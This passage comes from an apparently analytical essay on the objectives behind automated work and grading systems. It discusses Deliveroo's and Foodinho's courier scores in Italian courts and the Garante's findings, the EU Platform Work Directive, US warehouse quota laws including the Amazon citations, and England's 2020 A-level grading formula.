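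Deliveroo argued that a courier who was ill or on strike could log in and then decline every order. But the app checked each courier's location, so strikers would have had to travel to their delivery zone to protect their statistics, and sick couriers would have had to leave home. Strikers could have cancelled their shifts in advance, but Deliveroo could then have replaced them. The judge, Chiara Zompì, concluded that by treating these absences like any other, Deliveroo had indirectly discriminated against people with a lawful reason to be absent.

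### What Deliveroo's silence cost it

Under Italian discrimination law, the claimant must present facts from which a court can presume discrimination, and the company must then disprove it. The unions relied on Deliveroo's contract, its website and witnesses. They did not need a statistical study like the one that failed in the Atlanta petrol card case.

The unions said that cancelling less than 24 hours before a shift lowered a courier's statistics, which Deliveroo denied. Deliveroo never told the court how it calculated the statistics, and the judge held that it had to prove its account because it had the evidence. Deliveroo's website warned couriers that late cancellation might lower their statistics, and its witness, after first denying any effect on reliability, conceded that participation could suffer. The judge therefore accepted that late cancellation could count against a courier.

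This rule gives a company a stronger reason to explain itself than American credit notice rules do, because a court can resolve doubts against a company that withholds its formula. However, it does not require the company to disclose the formula. Deliveroo had to pay the unions €50,000 and publish the order on its website, but it did not have to publish its calculations.

Discrimination law also gave Deliveroo a good reason to explain its ranking. A company can defend a practice that indirectly discriminates by proving that it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. For this defence, Deliveroo would have had to say what the ranking was for and why it could not excuse illness or strikes. It argued only that recording missed shifts must be legitimate because the couriers were self-employed, which the judge found too abstract to count as proof. Deliveroo lost without stating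 the ranking's objective.

### A dependable supply of couriers, or an oversight?

The two criteria suggest that Deliveroo wanted a dependable supply of couriers at peak hours. Purificato (2021), in *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm*, explains that the system estimated how many couriers Deliveroo would need each week and offered a matching number of shifts. An unfilled shift on a Saturday evening means late meals, so Deliveroo had reason to favour couriers who turned up and worked weekends. Its standard contract told couriers that keeping their bookings and working at busy times might give them priority, so they could have guessed this much of the objective without a lawsuit.

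They could not have guessed how much weight Deliveroo gave to the error of ranking couriers as unreliable when they had been ill or on strike. A courier ranked this way loses future work, but Deliveroo loses little as long as somebody else takes the shift. Giving the error no weight might have been deliberate, or nobody might have thought about it.

The best evidence on this point came from Deliveroo's witness, who said that the company's internal procedures excused absences in only two situations: when an accident prevented a courier from continuing over consecutive shifts, and when Deliveroo's own site crashed. Staff could then use a program that simulated attendance or removed the missed shift from the calculation. The judge inferred that Deliveroo could have excused other absences and had consciously chosen not to.

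Her inference rules out the most innocent explanation, that nobody had considered excuses, but it does not show that Deliveroo wanted to punish strikers. A manager might have written those two exceptions to deter strikes or to avoid checking doctors' notes. The unions alleged that Deliveroo introduced the ranking around the time of the first couriers' strikes in 2017 and 2018. The judge did not have to decide whether the two were connected, because indirect discrimination does not depend on intent.

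Deliveroo had stopped using the ranking on 2 November 2020, eight weeks before the ruling, so the ruling did not lead to a corrected version. Its spokesperson dismissed the case as being about a "historic optional booking model" (Lomas, *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm*). The case also did not show how Deliveroo's other main system, an algorithm called Frank, chose among the couriers on a shift, because Deliveroo told the court that Frank assigned orders separately and played no part in the ranking.

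### The weights in Foodinho's excellence score

Foodinho, which runs the Glovo delivery service in Italy, also gave high-scoring couriers priority when booking shifts. Much more is known about its "excellence score" because the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, investigated it twice.

The Garante fined Foodinho €2.6 million and Deliveroo €2.5 million in 2021. The regulator found that Deliveroo had not been transparent enough about how it assigned orders and shifts, and ordered the company to check regularly that its algorithms gave correct results, according to JD Supra. It also found that Foodinho had breached the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions, according to Inside Privacy's *Italian Supervisory Authority Fines Foodinho Over Its Use of Performance Management Algorithms*.

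The death of Sebastian Galassi, a courier for Foodinho, prompted the second investigation. He died after a road accident during a delivery in Florence in October 2022. Foodinho closed his account and then sent him an automatic message about the closure. The company said an employee had closed the account by hand to prevent misuse, and it had sent the message by mistake. Inspectors later examined the software, including the score attached to Galassi's account, and recorded their findings in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024).

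The weights for the older score below come from *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*, the law firm Portolano Cavallo's account of the 2021 order. Foodinho gave inspectors the Florence weights in March 2023.

| What the score rewarded | Weight in the score behind the 2021 order | Weight in Florence, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders delivered | 10% | 45% |
| Productivity | 35% | Not a separate criterion |
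| Working at times of high demand | 35% | 17% |
| Customers' ratings | 15% | 33% |
| Restaurants' and shops' ratings | 5% | Not counted |
| Turning up for booked shifts | Not a separate criterion | 5% |

These weights are better evidence of the company's objective than the weights in a credit score would be. Foodinho chose what the excellence score rewarded, rather than training it to predict an outcome as a lender would, and couriers who wanted good shifts had to meet those criteria. In Florence, customers' ratings counted for about twice as much as work at peak times, whereas in the older score peak-time work had counted for more than twice as much as ratings.

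The comparison is only approximate, because the criteria changed and each city has its own weights. The weights also do not show why Foodinho changed them. It might have given peak hours less weight because it had more couriers, or raised the weight on ratings to keep customers from leaving for a competitor.

The way Foodinho calculated the score made the weights harder to interpret. It rescaled each criterion so that the lowest-scoring courier in the city got 0 and the highest got 5. If ratings in a city ranged only from 4 to 5, a courier with 4.5 got

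(4.5 − 4) / (5 − 4) × 5 = 2.5,

and one with 4 got nothing. On a criterion worth 33 per cent, the courier with 4 would lose 1.65 points out of 5 to the best-rated colleague, although customers had been nearly as happy with both. A courier who knew only the weights would not expect such a small difference to matter so much. Foodinho told the Garante in February 2024 that it intended to abandon this rescaling, so the investigation may have changed part of the design as well as revealing it.

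### What Foodinho said and what inspectors found

Foodinho told couriers in its privacy notices that it created no profiles and made no automated decisions. Garante Privacy found that it did both when calculating the excellence score, assigning orders and blocking accounts. Foodinho maintained that its staff played a meaningful part, for example by manually raising the number of couriers allowed on a shift. But adding places to a shift does not change which couriers get to book first.

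Other discrepancies look more like confusion than concealment. Inspectors noticed that the app exchanged a value called "rating" as well as the excellence score. Foodinho's representatives first said they did not know what the rating meant. The inspection record then describes it as a variable used in the excellence score. Foodinho later explained that it was left over from an older version of the app and had been fixed at 4.5 for every courier since 2021. A related value, which the system still calculated from customers' feedback, belonged to a way of working that Glovo did not use in Italy.

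The software also listed "Bad rating" and "Many reassignments" as possible reasons for blocking a courier. Foodinho said it did not use these reasons in Italy, and removed them in February 2024. In its terms, Foodinho reserved the right to close any account "for any reason or no reason", although it told inspectors that it closed accounts only in specific situations.

Part of the difficulty was that Foodinho had not built the software. Its Spanish parent company owned the platform and supplied it to subsidiaries in other countries. Foodinho argued that the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, had no jurisdiction because the parent determined how the platform worked. The Garante answered that Foodinho had signed the couriers' contracts and was responsible for their data. Strandburg's warning about agencies that cannot explain their vendors' tools also applies here, although the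 vendor was Foodinho's own parent.

The Garante fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 couriers, according to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches*. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) records that the Garante also ordered the company to prevent discriminatory use of customers' feedback. Foodinho had said that it saw no risk of discrimination because the score did not consider characteristics such as sex, race or age. Because the Garante knew the criteria, it could question what they measured. It replied that ratings can reflect how customers perceive a courier, and that measures of delivery performance can disadvantage people because of their age, sex or health.

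### A duty to state the aims

Italy's Legislative Decree 104/2022 came closer than the GDPR does to requiring companies to state a system's objective. From August 2022, employers and companies that hire the self-employed had to tell workers about automated systems used to hire, manage, evaluate or dismiss them. They had to disclose which aspects of the job a system affected, the system's aims and logic, and the main parameters used to program or train it. They also had to describe how they checked and corrected its decisions, how accurate it was, and whether the measures of accuracy might have discriminatory effects. New workers were entitled to this information before they started.

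In May 2023, the government narrowed the duty to cover only "fully" automated systems. A company could then avoid it by showing that people took a real part in the decision. Foodinho made this argument in two courts and lost in both.

In mid-2023, the Palermo court found that Foodinho had not proved its staff were involved, and that even if they were, they only entered data or started the system and the software did the rest. In the passages Garante Privacy quotes, the court held that Foodinho still had to inform the unions after the amendment, except about systems or parts of systems protected by trade secrecy. This exception could matter a great deal, because a company is likely to call the formula behind a score a trade secret.

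In Turin, unions had specifically asked for the aims of the excellence score. *L'informativa sulla trasparenza algoritmica* (2023), a legal journal's summary of the court's decree of 5 August 2023, repeats what is apparently Foodinho's own description of the score, that it took account of couriers' actual willingness to use the platform and acted as an intermediary between customers, shops and couriers. The court disagreed, calling Foodinho an employer that used the score to analyse and predict couriers' performance and reliability, and then decided automatically who could book first.

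One description is the stated objective, and the other is a court's view of the real one. Both can fit the same weights, because a courier who delivers many orders is both willing to work and productive, and a platform that matches supply with demand needs both qualities. But the court's description makes clear that Foodinho was judging its workers, which the word "intermediary" obscures. The court's description does not show how Foodinho weighed deliveries against ratings, so the Florence weights are more useful for specifying the score.

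The unions won a right to information, but Foodinho didn't issue its first notice under the decree until May 2023, nine months late. By the end of 2022, 7,405 couriers had started work without one. The Garante found that the May 2023 notice omitted the logic of the systems and their main parameters. After Foodinho revised it in February 2024, the Garante still objected, mainly because it lacked information on checks, accuracy and discrimination. In March 2024, the Turin court also ruled that a notice Foodinho had produced did not comply.

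Lawsuits and inspections had therefore improved the disclosure. The regulator did not list the aims among the items missing from either version, which suggests that a company can meet a duty to state its aims by describing them in fairly general terms. The exact weights for Florence came from an inspection, before Foodinho had issued any notice.

### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) covers people who work through apps such as Glovo, Deliveroo and Uber. It presumes they are employees if the platform controls their work, and it regulates algorithmic management. Four of its articles deal with explaining automated systems.

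| Article | What the platform must do | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Disclose the main parameters of automated decision-making systems and their relative importance | Workers, their representatives and, on request, authorities |
| 10 | Have people regularly evaluate the systems' effects, and let only a human suspend or close an account | Workers, whose representatives take part in the evaluation |
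| 11 | Explain decisions, give written reasons for the most serious ones, such as closing an account or refusing payment, and review them on request | The worker affected |
| 13 | Inform and consult before introducing automated systems or substantially changing their use | Workers' representatives, who may call on an expert |

Article 9 covers systems that support decisions as well as those that make them, so a platform cannot avoid it by having an employee approve the software's recommendations, as Uber tried to do under the GDPR and Foodinho under the amended Italian decree. The "relative importance" requirement should also oblige a platform to reveal at least roughly how it weights a score like Foodinho's.

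The Directive requires less disclosure about objectives than the Italian decree does. A platform must disclose the aim of its monitoring, but for systems that make decisions, Article 9 requires it to disclose parameters and grounds, not aims. A union could learn that an app gives distance more weight than ratings when assigning orders, and still not know whether the company wants to minimise customers' waiting time or its own costs.

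Article 11 helps most when there is a definite decision to explain. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, points out that many workers on online marketplaces receive fewer and fewer offers. The cause might be falling demand, customers' preferences or a change in the ranking, but the worker can't tell which from an empty calendar. Wang suggests recording the date of each ranking change and the work available at the time. Couriers in Deliveroo's third group had a similar problem, because they received no letter saying that they had lost a particular shift.

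EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. Only four did so in time, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026), a report for EUobserver. The day before, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) had listed only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which the Hungarian news site 444 lists with those three in the keywords of its article *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026).

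Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Their workers can seldom rely on the new rights yet, because individuals generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has made it law. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that are late, as it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistleblowers.

*Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) discusses the use of subcontractors in German food delivery and supports requiring platforms to employ couriers directly. When a subcontractor is the courier's formal employer, it may be the wrong company to ask for an explanation, because it may know no more about the platform's software than Foodinho's staff knew about the "rating" value.

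### Bargaining over the weights

Some trade unionists wanted a say in these systems well before the law entitled them to information about them. Susanna Camusso, a former leader of the Bologna unions' confederation, the CGIL, argued about three years before that ruling that unions should negotiate over platforms' algorithms, according to VareseNews' *Il giudice dà ragione al rider, l'algoritmo è discriminatorio* (2021). Such negotiations could cover Foodinho's score, for example.

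Imagine two couriers in Florence. One works long weekdays and looks after her children at weekends, so she scores 5 for orders delivered but 1 for high-demand shifts. Her colleague works fewer hours but most weekends, and scores 3 and 5. Both have 4 for customers' ratings and 5 for turning up. With the 2023 weights, her total is

0.45 × 5 + 0.17 × 1 + 0.33 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 3.99,

and his is 3.77, so she ranks higher. If Foodinho moved ten percentage points from orders delivered to high-demand shifts, her total would fall to 3.59 and his would rise to 3.97.

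If Foodinho explained this to her alone, she would learn that her weekend score was too low. She could then start working weekends or accept worse shifts. A union that learned of the change in advance could oppose it, or offer to accept it if Foodinho excused absences for illness and childcare. Such an agreement would settle how much Foodinho could value peak hours over other work and which absences it could not punish. For a score with weights set by hand, the agreement would specify a large part of the objective.

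A union also has evidence that a single courier lacks. In Bologna, a union official testified that couriers had been reluctant to strike because they feared losing future shifts. A courier who stayed at work for this reason had not been refused a shift or lost any score, so there was no decision to complain about or have explained. Only someone who had talked to many couriers could see the pattern.

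Negotiation also has drawbacks. The union would have to choose between the parent and her colleague, and customers and restaurants would not be represented. The two sides might also agree on a weight of 17 per cent for peak hours without agreeing on why it was right. Sunstein would probably see that as an advantage. The agreement would still give engineers a definite number, but it would not help them decide what to do when demand changed or a new criterion became available.

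The greater obstacle is that knowing the weights does not give a union the power to change them. The Palermo and Turin rulings entitled unions only to information about Foodinho's systems, and the Directive requires platforms to consult workers' representatives but not to reach agreement with them. Article 4 of Italy's Workers' Statute of 1970 offers more leverage, because it requires an employer to get either a union agreement or official permission before using equipment that can monitor workers remotely. The Garante ordered Foodinho to comply with the Statute's rules on monitoring, although the company had argued that they did not cover self-employed couriers. Since a union agreement would save the company from having to apply to the authorities, a union could offer its consent in exchange for a change in the score.

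Disclosure to a union is therefore more likely to help specify an objective than disclosure to one worker, provided that the union has some bargaining power and the company sets the weights by hand. It would help less if a learned system assigned the orders, because training would determine the importance of each parameter. A company that agreed to change one by hand might only make the system worse at what it was trained to do. The union would need to negotiate over the target variable, which Article 9 does not expressly require the platform to disclose.

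## Amazon warehouses and laws that require work quotas to be written down

Since January 2022, a California law known as AB 701 has required large warehouse employers to put their work quotas in writing. It makes the employer state the target itself, which the American rules on credit notices and the EU's Platform Work Directive do not.

Amazon is the main reason such laws exist. The company has tracked warehouse workers' speed through their handheld scanners and fired those who were too slow, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Fights States on Defining Quotas in Warehouse Safety Laws* (2024), and legislators consistently cite its injury rates. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon followed California in passing such laws, according to *Warehouse Quota Notice Laws* by Sarchet, Anthony and colleagues. Connecticut's law took effect in July 2026, and Rhode Island's will take effect in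 January 2027.

### What a California employer has to write down

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 701* (2021) requires employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse, or 1,000 across the state, to describe each quota in writing when they hire someone. It defines a quota as a requirement to work at a specified speed, or to complete a set number of tasks or handle a set amount of material, within a period no longer than a shift, if the employee may be penalised for missing it. The written description must include the number of tasks, the time allowed and the possible penalties. An employer may not punish anyone for missing a quota it has not disclosed.

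A notice that reads "pack 200 boxes an hour or receive a warning" gives a target variable, boxes packed per hour, and a cut-off, 200. It does not explain why the employer chose 200, but a series of notices can offer a clue. The legislature was concerned that employers raise quotas to offset minimum wage increases. If a warehouse raises pay from $15 to $16.50 an hour and the hourly quota from 200 boxes to 220, labour still costs 7.5 cents a box. A worker who kept both notices could reasonably suspect that her employer is holding that cost constant.

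The law also bans quotas that prevent workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the bathroom (including the walk there) or following safety rules. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Warehouse Quotas (Assembly Bill 701)* adds that a quota may not be so high that anyone who takes these breaks will miss it.

Anyone who knows the quota can check this. If the quota is 1,600 items in eight paid hours, a worker who takes two ten-minute rest breaks and spends 20 minutes on trips to the bathroom has seven hours and 20 minutes to meet it. She therefore has to handle about 218 items an hour, rather than the 200 the quota suggests. If she cannot do that safely, the quota is probably unlawful.

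A worker who believes a quota made her miss a break or violate a safety rule can ask for the written description again, along with her own work-speed data for the past 90 days. The employer has 21 days to answer. A former employee can ask once. But the law does not require employers to set quotas or measure work speed, and an employer that doesn't measure it has no data to provide.

### The citations against Amazon

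California's Labor Commissioner, Lilia García-Brower, fined Amazon $5,901,700 in May 2024 over two warehouses east of Los Angeles, in Moreno Valley and Redlands. Her office alleged 59,017 violations between 20 October 2023 and 9 March 2024, at $100 each, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Violating California's Warehouse Quotas* (2024). 404 Media's *California Fines Amazon $6 Million for 59,017 Separate Warehouse Violations* attributes 46,697 of them to Moreno Valley. With nearly 3,000 workers affected, according to KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*, the total works out at about one violation per worker per week.

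Amazon allegedly gave workers no written notice of their quotas. Carrie Stone, who worked at Moreno Valley, said at a press conference that her manager had written her up for missing the target by 1 per cent. "I didn't even know what the target was for the day," she said (CalMatters, 2024). Her colleague Veronica Kern said a manager had told her she was in the bottom 5 per cent of workers. She said managers would show people live data and tell them they were falling short, but often didn't tell them what the target was (Los Angeles Times, *Amazon fined nearly $6 million for violations at Inland Empire warehouses*, 2024).

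Amazon replied that it has no fixed quotas. Its spokesperson, Maureen Lynch Vogel, said the company evaluates each person over a long period and against the performance of the whole site. She said evaluations also depend on the number of orders and staffing levels, and called this "a very intricate process". Another spokesperson told Bloomberg Law that workers can look up their figures at digital kiosks and compare them with their colleagues'.

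These statements are compatible with Stone's account. A manager can only judge that someone missed a target by 1 per cent if a number exists by then, but Amazon may have calculated that number afterwards from her colleagues' speeds. In that case, no manager could have told her the target at the start of the shift.

Amazon appealed against the citations. CalMatters expected the appeals to take years, and no ruling had been reported by early December 2026. In its defence, Amazon has publicly described the kind of standard it uses, but it has not said how long the "long period" is, how it adjusts for orders and staffing, or what share of workers it considers too slow. Kern's bottom 5 per cent may or may not have been the cut-off.

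### Whether a ranking is a quota

The Commissioner argues that workers have a quota if they must keep up a certain speed or face discipline, whatever the employer calls it. Her department's guidance supports a broad reading of "quota", because its examples include clearing every package from a conveyor belt, where the number of packages depends on the speed of the belt.

Amazon can argue that its standard isn't "specified", as California's definition requires. An employer chooses how fast a belt runs, but the speed of the slowest 5 per cent depends on what 200 people happen to do that week. The definition also covers only periods up to the length of a shift, and Amazon says it judges people over much longer ones. But a speed in items per hour is still an hourly measure when the employer averages it over a month. The argument about "specified" is harder to answer from the text, although accepting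 it would let any employer avoid the law by replacing a numerical quota with a ranking.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-1* (2026) removed the doubt by expressly counting the ranking of an employee against others as a quota. Sarchet and colleagues describe this as new among the state laws. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Warehouse Worker Protection Act* (2026) kept California's definition, so Amazon could make the same argument there.

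### Why a relative cut-off rises

A warehouse with 200 workers might warn the slowest 5 per cent each week. In the first week, that means the ten who handled fewer than 180 items an hour. If all 200 then speed up by 10 per cent, the same ten are still the slowest and get warned again. The cut-off is now 198, though the company has neither chosen nor announced a higher target.

Anyone who keeps to her old speed is worse off. If the ten slowest workers had been handling 170 to 179 items, they now handle at least 187. A colleague who stayed at 185, which was safe the week before, is now the slowest person in the building.

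The formula can lower the cut-off as well as raise it. If everybody slowed down by 10 per cent, the cut-off would fall to 162 and ten workers would still get warnings. The pressure to work faster comes from each worker trying to stay out of the bottom ten, which they can do only by pushing somebody else into it. At the press conference, Stone's colleagues described trying not to be the slowest in their departments. Dismissals can also raise the cut-off. If the company replaces its ten slowest workers with ten who handle more than 190 items, the next ten slowest get the warnings, and the cut-off rises even though none of the remaining 190 workers has changed pace.

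A ranking can also penalise workers for taking breaks that no quota forbids. Suppose everyone handles 210 items an hour while working. People who skip their breaks finish an eight-hour day with 1,680 items, while a worker who takes her 40 minutes finishes with 1,540. If most of her colleagues skip theirs, she ends up at the bottom. The employer can avoid this by leaving break time out of the calculation, but she can check this only if she knows how it calculates her speed.

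Ranking is arguably fairer than a fixed target, however. If a conveyor fault slows everyone by a quarter, a worker who normally handles 220 items manages only 165 and misses a fixed target of 180. A ranking automatically adjusts for problems that slow everyone, and Lynch Vogel's remarks about orders and staffing suggest that Amazon values this. A company might rank its workers to judge them fairly or to keep the pace rising, and the rule would look the same in both cases.

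Records of past warnings could help distinguish these objectives. A company that only wanted to allow for bad days would have little reason to warn ten people in a week when all 200 had worked quickly under normal conditions. If it did so week after week while the cut-off rose from 180 to 198, it would at least be accepting a continual increase in speed.

### How a law could make employers state a relative rule

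Aarti Chandan, a lawyer who represents employers, told Bloomberg Law that written notice is "tricky" under a system like Amazon's because the expected level of productivity might change from day to day. This is a good objection to publishing a number in advance, but the rule that generates the number can stay the same for years and can be written in one sentence: "Each week we warn the 5 per cent of your department who handled the fewest items per hour over the past month." To write it, the employer has to decide what it measures, whom it compares, over what period, and how many people it will warn.

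That sentence may not qualify as a quota notice under California's law, because the description has to include "the quantified number of tasks". If the Commissioner wins, Amazon might have to fix a number in advance or stop disciplining people by rank. The newer laws handle changing standards in different ways.

| State | Does a ranking count as a quota? | What happens when a quota changes | Access to colleagues' data |
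|---|---|---|---|
| California | Disputed | No separate notice rule, but no discipline for missing an undisclosed quota | None |
| Connecticut | Yes, and it may not be the only basis of a standard | Notice before the change, and a written description within two business days after it | Combined data for similar employees over 90 days |
| Rhode Island | Not mentioned | Written notice two days before the change, and no discipline until two days after the notice | Combined data for comparable employees |

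Advance notice turns a relative rule into a fixed one for the week. If the warehouse looks at last week's speeds and announces 180 as next week's cut-off, a worker at 190 no longer has to worry about how fast her colleagues are, and nobody gets a warning if all 200 workers reach 180. The company can still raise the cut-off every week, but it has to do so openly. The cut-off also stops adjusting automatically for bad days, unless the company writes an allowance into the notice.

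Data about colleagues may not show the cutoff for the slowest 5 per cent, because an employer might supply only an average. In a department that averages 220 items an hour, the cutoff could be 180 if speeds vary widely, or 205 if they don't. Connecticut's Act does not specify which figures the employer must provide.

Another approach is to require employers to say how they will measure the standards for a quota, as Minnesota's law does (Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry, 2024). The U.S. Congress' *Warehouse Worker Protection Act* (2025), a bill introduced by Senator Markey, goes further. It would cover "express or implied" standards, including those used to rank people, and would make employers explain how they calculate their performance targets. Employers would have to give any worker they punished for missing a quota a written comparison of her work with the quota. The bill would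 also ban punishment based solely on ranking a worker against her colleagues or her own past performance.

Connecticut already bans standards based "solely" on ranking, which leaves employers some room, since Amazon could say that it also considers tenure, safety and the number of orders. Business groups still regard the law as a serious threat. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce predicts in *Bill Makes Connecticut the Worst State for Warehouse Workers* (2026) that the law will drive warehouse operators to leave. The Yankee Institute notes in *Connecticut's Warehouse Mandate Is Getting National Attention — for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) that the Chamber singled out the restriction on comparing workers with their peers. Both organisations campaigned against the law. By December 2026 it had been in force for only five months, too short a time to test the prediction.

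A worker would probably learn most from a notice that gave both the rule and the cut-offs it had produced over the previous 90 days. She could then estimate how fast she needed to work, and anyone who compared notices over a year could see whether the pace was rising. Comparing notices is more useful for identifying the objective, because it would show an increase even if no manager had decided on one.

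### Compliance and injuries since the laws took effect

Some employers have started giving workers notice of their quotas. García-Brower said in June 2024 that her office had made nearly 100 visits to warehouses and met "overwhelming compliance" from many employers. She estimated that about 4,900 workers would receive quota notices and be protected from discipline as a result. Her office had also cited four other employers since the previous autumn. Amazon's fines made up about three-quarters of the $7.8 million total. These figures do not show whether any employer lowered a quota.

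Other states have enforced their laws on a smaller scale. Minnesota fined Amazon $10,500 for two violations at its Shakopee warehouse, including failing to give workers their quota in writing before expecting them to meet it. Amazon contested this too. Washington's first case involved a Safeway distribution centre that changed its quotas during the day. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Warehouse quota violations result in fines for Auburn distribution center* (2025) explains that an employer must update the written description whenever the quota changes, even several times a day. Safeway appealed against fines of more than $26,000. A regulator that requires this is unlikely to accept that a number recalculated every week is impossible to write down.

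The effect on injuries is much less clear. CalMatters found that in 2023 the Moreno Valley warehouse reported 6.3 serious injuries per 100 workers and the Redlands warehouse reported 8.9. The average for California warehouses was 4.8. Figures for a single year cannot show what the law changed, especially at warehouses that allegedly ignored it. Amazon says its injury rates have improved substantially since 2019, but that period began more than two years before AB 701 took effect. A fair test would compare injuries and working speeds before and after employers began issuing notices, then compare the changes with those at similar warehouses in states without such a law.

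Washington has also tried to address hazards at an Amazon warehouse through ordinary safety law. In October 2024 a state appeals board upheld the dismissal of four citations, and a further appeal was to follow, according to HR Grapevine's *Courtroom win for Amazon over safety, but Superior Court appeal coming* (2024). A disclosure rule should be easier to enforce than a claim that the work is dangerous, because an inspector can ask to see the notice. It loses that advantage if an employer can successfully argue that it has no number to write down, and Amazon's appeal in California may decide whether it can.

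## Exam grades in England and university places in France

In the summer of 2020, England graded most of its school-leavers by comparing them with one another, similar to how Amazon compares warehouse workers with their colleagues. Teachers ranked the pupils taking each subject, and a formula decided how many would get each grade. No law was used to give pupils individual explanations, so the case shows what becomes known when a public body has to automate a decision but need not explain it to the person affected. French law entitles people to know the criteria behind a public body's algorithmic decision and how they were weighted, but it largely exempts universities when they choose their students.

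### How England calculated grades without exams

On 18 March 2020, the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Exam boards still had to issue about 718,000 grades at A level, the qualification on which most English university offers depend. The exams regulator, Ofqual, asked schools for the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved in each subject and a ranking of all the pupils in that subject.

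Ofqual trusted teachers' rankings of pupils more than the grades they predicted. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, the technical report Ofqual published on results day, explains that research had found people are better at comparing pupils than at predicting their marks, and that teachers tend to be optimistic. If ten pupils each have a 60 per cent chance of an A, a teacher can reasonably predict an A for all of them, but only about six will get it. Teachers' grades would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent.

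For most pupils, the model therefore ignored the teachers' grades. It started from the grades that the school's pupils had got in the subject over the previous three years, and adjusted them if this year's pupils had done better or worse in their GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. For each grade, the predicted share of pupils reaching it was

*P* = *c* + *r* × (*q* − *p*).

Here *c* is the share of the school's past pupils who reached the grade. The other two shares come from national figures linking GCSE results to A-level grades, where *p* is the share those figures would have predicted for the past pupils and *q* is the share they predict for this year's. The proportion of pupils with GCSE records is *r*, taken from whichever period has the lower proportion, so the adjustment counts for less when records are missing. The exam boards then assigned the predicted grades in order of the teachers'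 ranking, starting from the top.

Suppose 20 pupils at a school are taking biology and 60 took it over the previous three years, none of whom got an A*. The 60 all had middling GCSE results, and so do 19 of this year's pupils. The twentieth has results in the top tenth nationally, and her teachers rank her first and predict an A*. In the illustrative national figures in Ofqual's report, 36.1 per cent of pupils with results like hers get an A*, against 0.5 per cent of the middling ones. So *p* is 0.5 per cent and *q* is (36.1 + 19 × 0.5) / 20, or about 2.3 per cent. If nobody's records are missing, the model predicts

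0 + 1 × (2.3 − 0.5) = 1.8 per cent.

In a class of 20, one pupil is 5 per cent. The predicted 1.8 per cent is closer to zero than to 5, so the school is allotted no A*s, and its best biologist gets an A at most. If one classmate's GCSEs had been as good as hers, the prediction would have been about 3.6 per cent, and she would have got her A*.

Finally, the boards moved the grade boundaries nationally to bring each subject's results in line with a national prediction. This could have raised her grade, but only by lowering the boundary for everyone, and without anyone looking at her work.

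Ofqual made an exception for small classes because a handful of past results is poor evidence. It measured size by combining this year's entries, *n*, with the entries in the past data, *m*, as a harmonic mean:

*H* = 1 / (0.5/*n* + 0.5/*m*).

If *H* was below 5, pupils received their teachers' grades. Between 5 and 15, the model combined those grades with its own, and above 15 the teachers' grades had no influence. A school that enters the same number of pupils every year has three times as many past pupils as current ones, which makes *H* one and a half times the class size. At such a school, pupils therefore received their teachers' grades in classes of three or fewer, while those grades had no effect in classes of more than ten. If the strong pupil's school had always entered three pupils for biology, she would have kept her A*.

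### Which pupils lost out

The model lowered 39.1 per cent of A-level grades (about 280,000), nearly always by one grade. It raised 2.2 per cent and left the rest unchanged. Many of the lowered grades had probably been too high. The serious error was to lower a grade that the pupil would have earned in an exam, and nobody can count how often that happened because no exams were held.

When Ofqual tested the model on 2019 data, more than 90 per cent of its predictions were within one grade of the actual grade in 51 of 55 subjects. This test is generous because it counts a prediction of B as accurate for a pupil who earned an A, even though she can lose her university place if she needed the A.

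Results also differed by type of school, as Ofqual reported for places with entries in all three years from 2018.

| Type of school or college | Grades at A or A*, 2019 | Grades at A or A*, 2020 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
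| Sixth-form or further education college | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Independent schools, which charge fees, gained more than twice as many percentage points as comprehensives. Relative to their 2019 results, both gained roughly a tenth, while the colleges gained almost nothing. Class size probably explains much of this, since colleges tend to teach large groups. In music, 69 per cent of schools had so few entrants that their teachers' grades stood, and the share of As and A*s rose by 16.5 percentage points. In psychology, only 8 per cent of schools had so few entrants, and the share rose by half a point.

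Ofqual had foreseen that small classes would do well. Holding the national total fixed would have meant marking large classes down to offset generous grades in small ones, so Ofqual decided to let the total rise and used simulations to choose the thresholds. In simulations where teachers put 30 per cent of pupils one grade too high, thresholds of 5 and 15 raised the share of pupils getting at least an A by 0.89 percentage points. Stricter thresholds of 1 and 10 raised it by 0.43 points, and looser ones of 10 and 20 by 1.51.

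This is the sort of trade-off that Coyle and Weller expected explanation to expose, and here it was expressed in numbers. Ofqual had to work it out to automate grading, because the software needed thresholds. But Ofqual published it on the day pupils received their grades, when it was too late for anyone to ask for a different choice.

### Whether the aim was secret

In her Brookings essay, Coyle called the grading algorithm a remarkable example of what happens without well-defined goals. She wrote that it was intended to prevent grade inflation, but that this "had not been stated publicly beforehand". If it had been, she argued, statisticians might have warned of the consequences.

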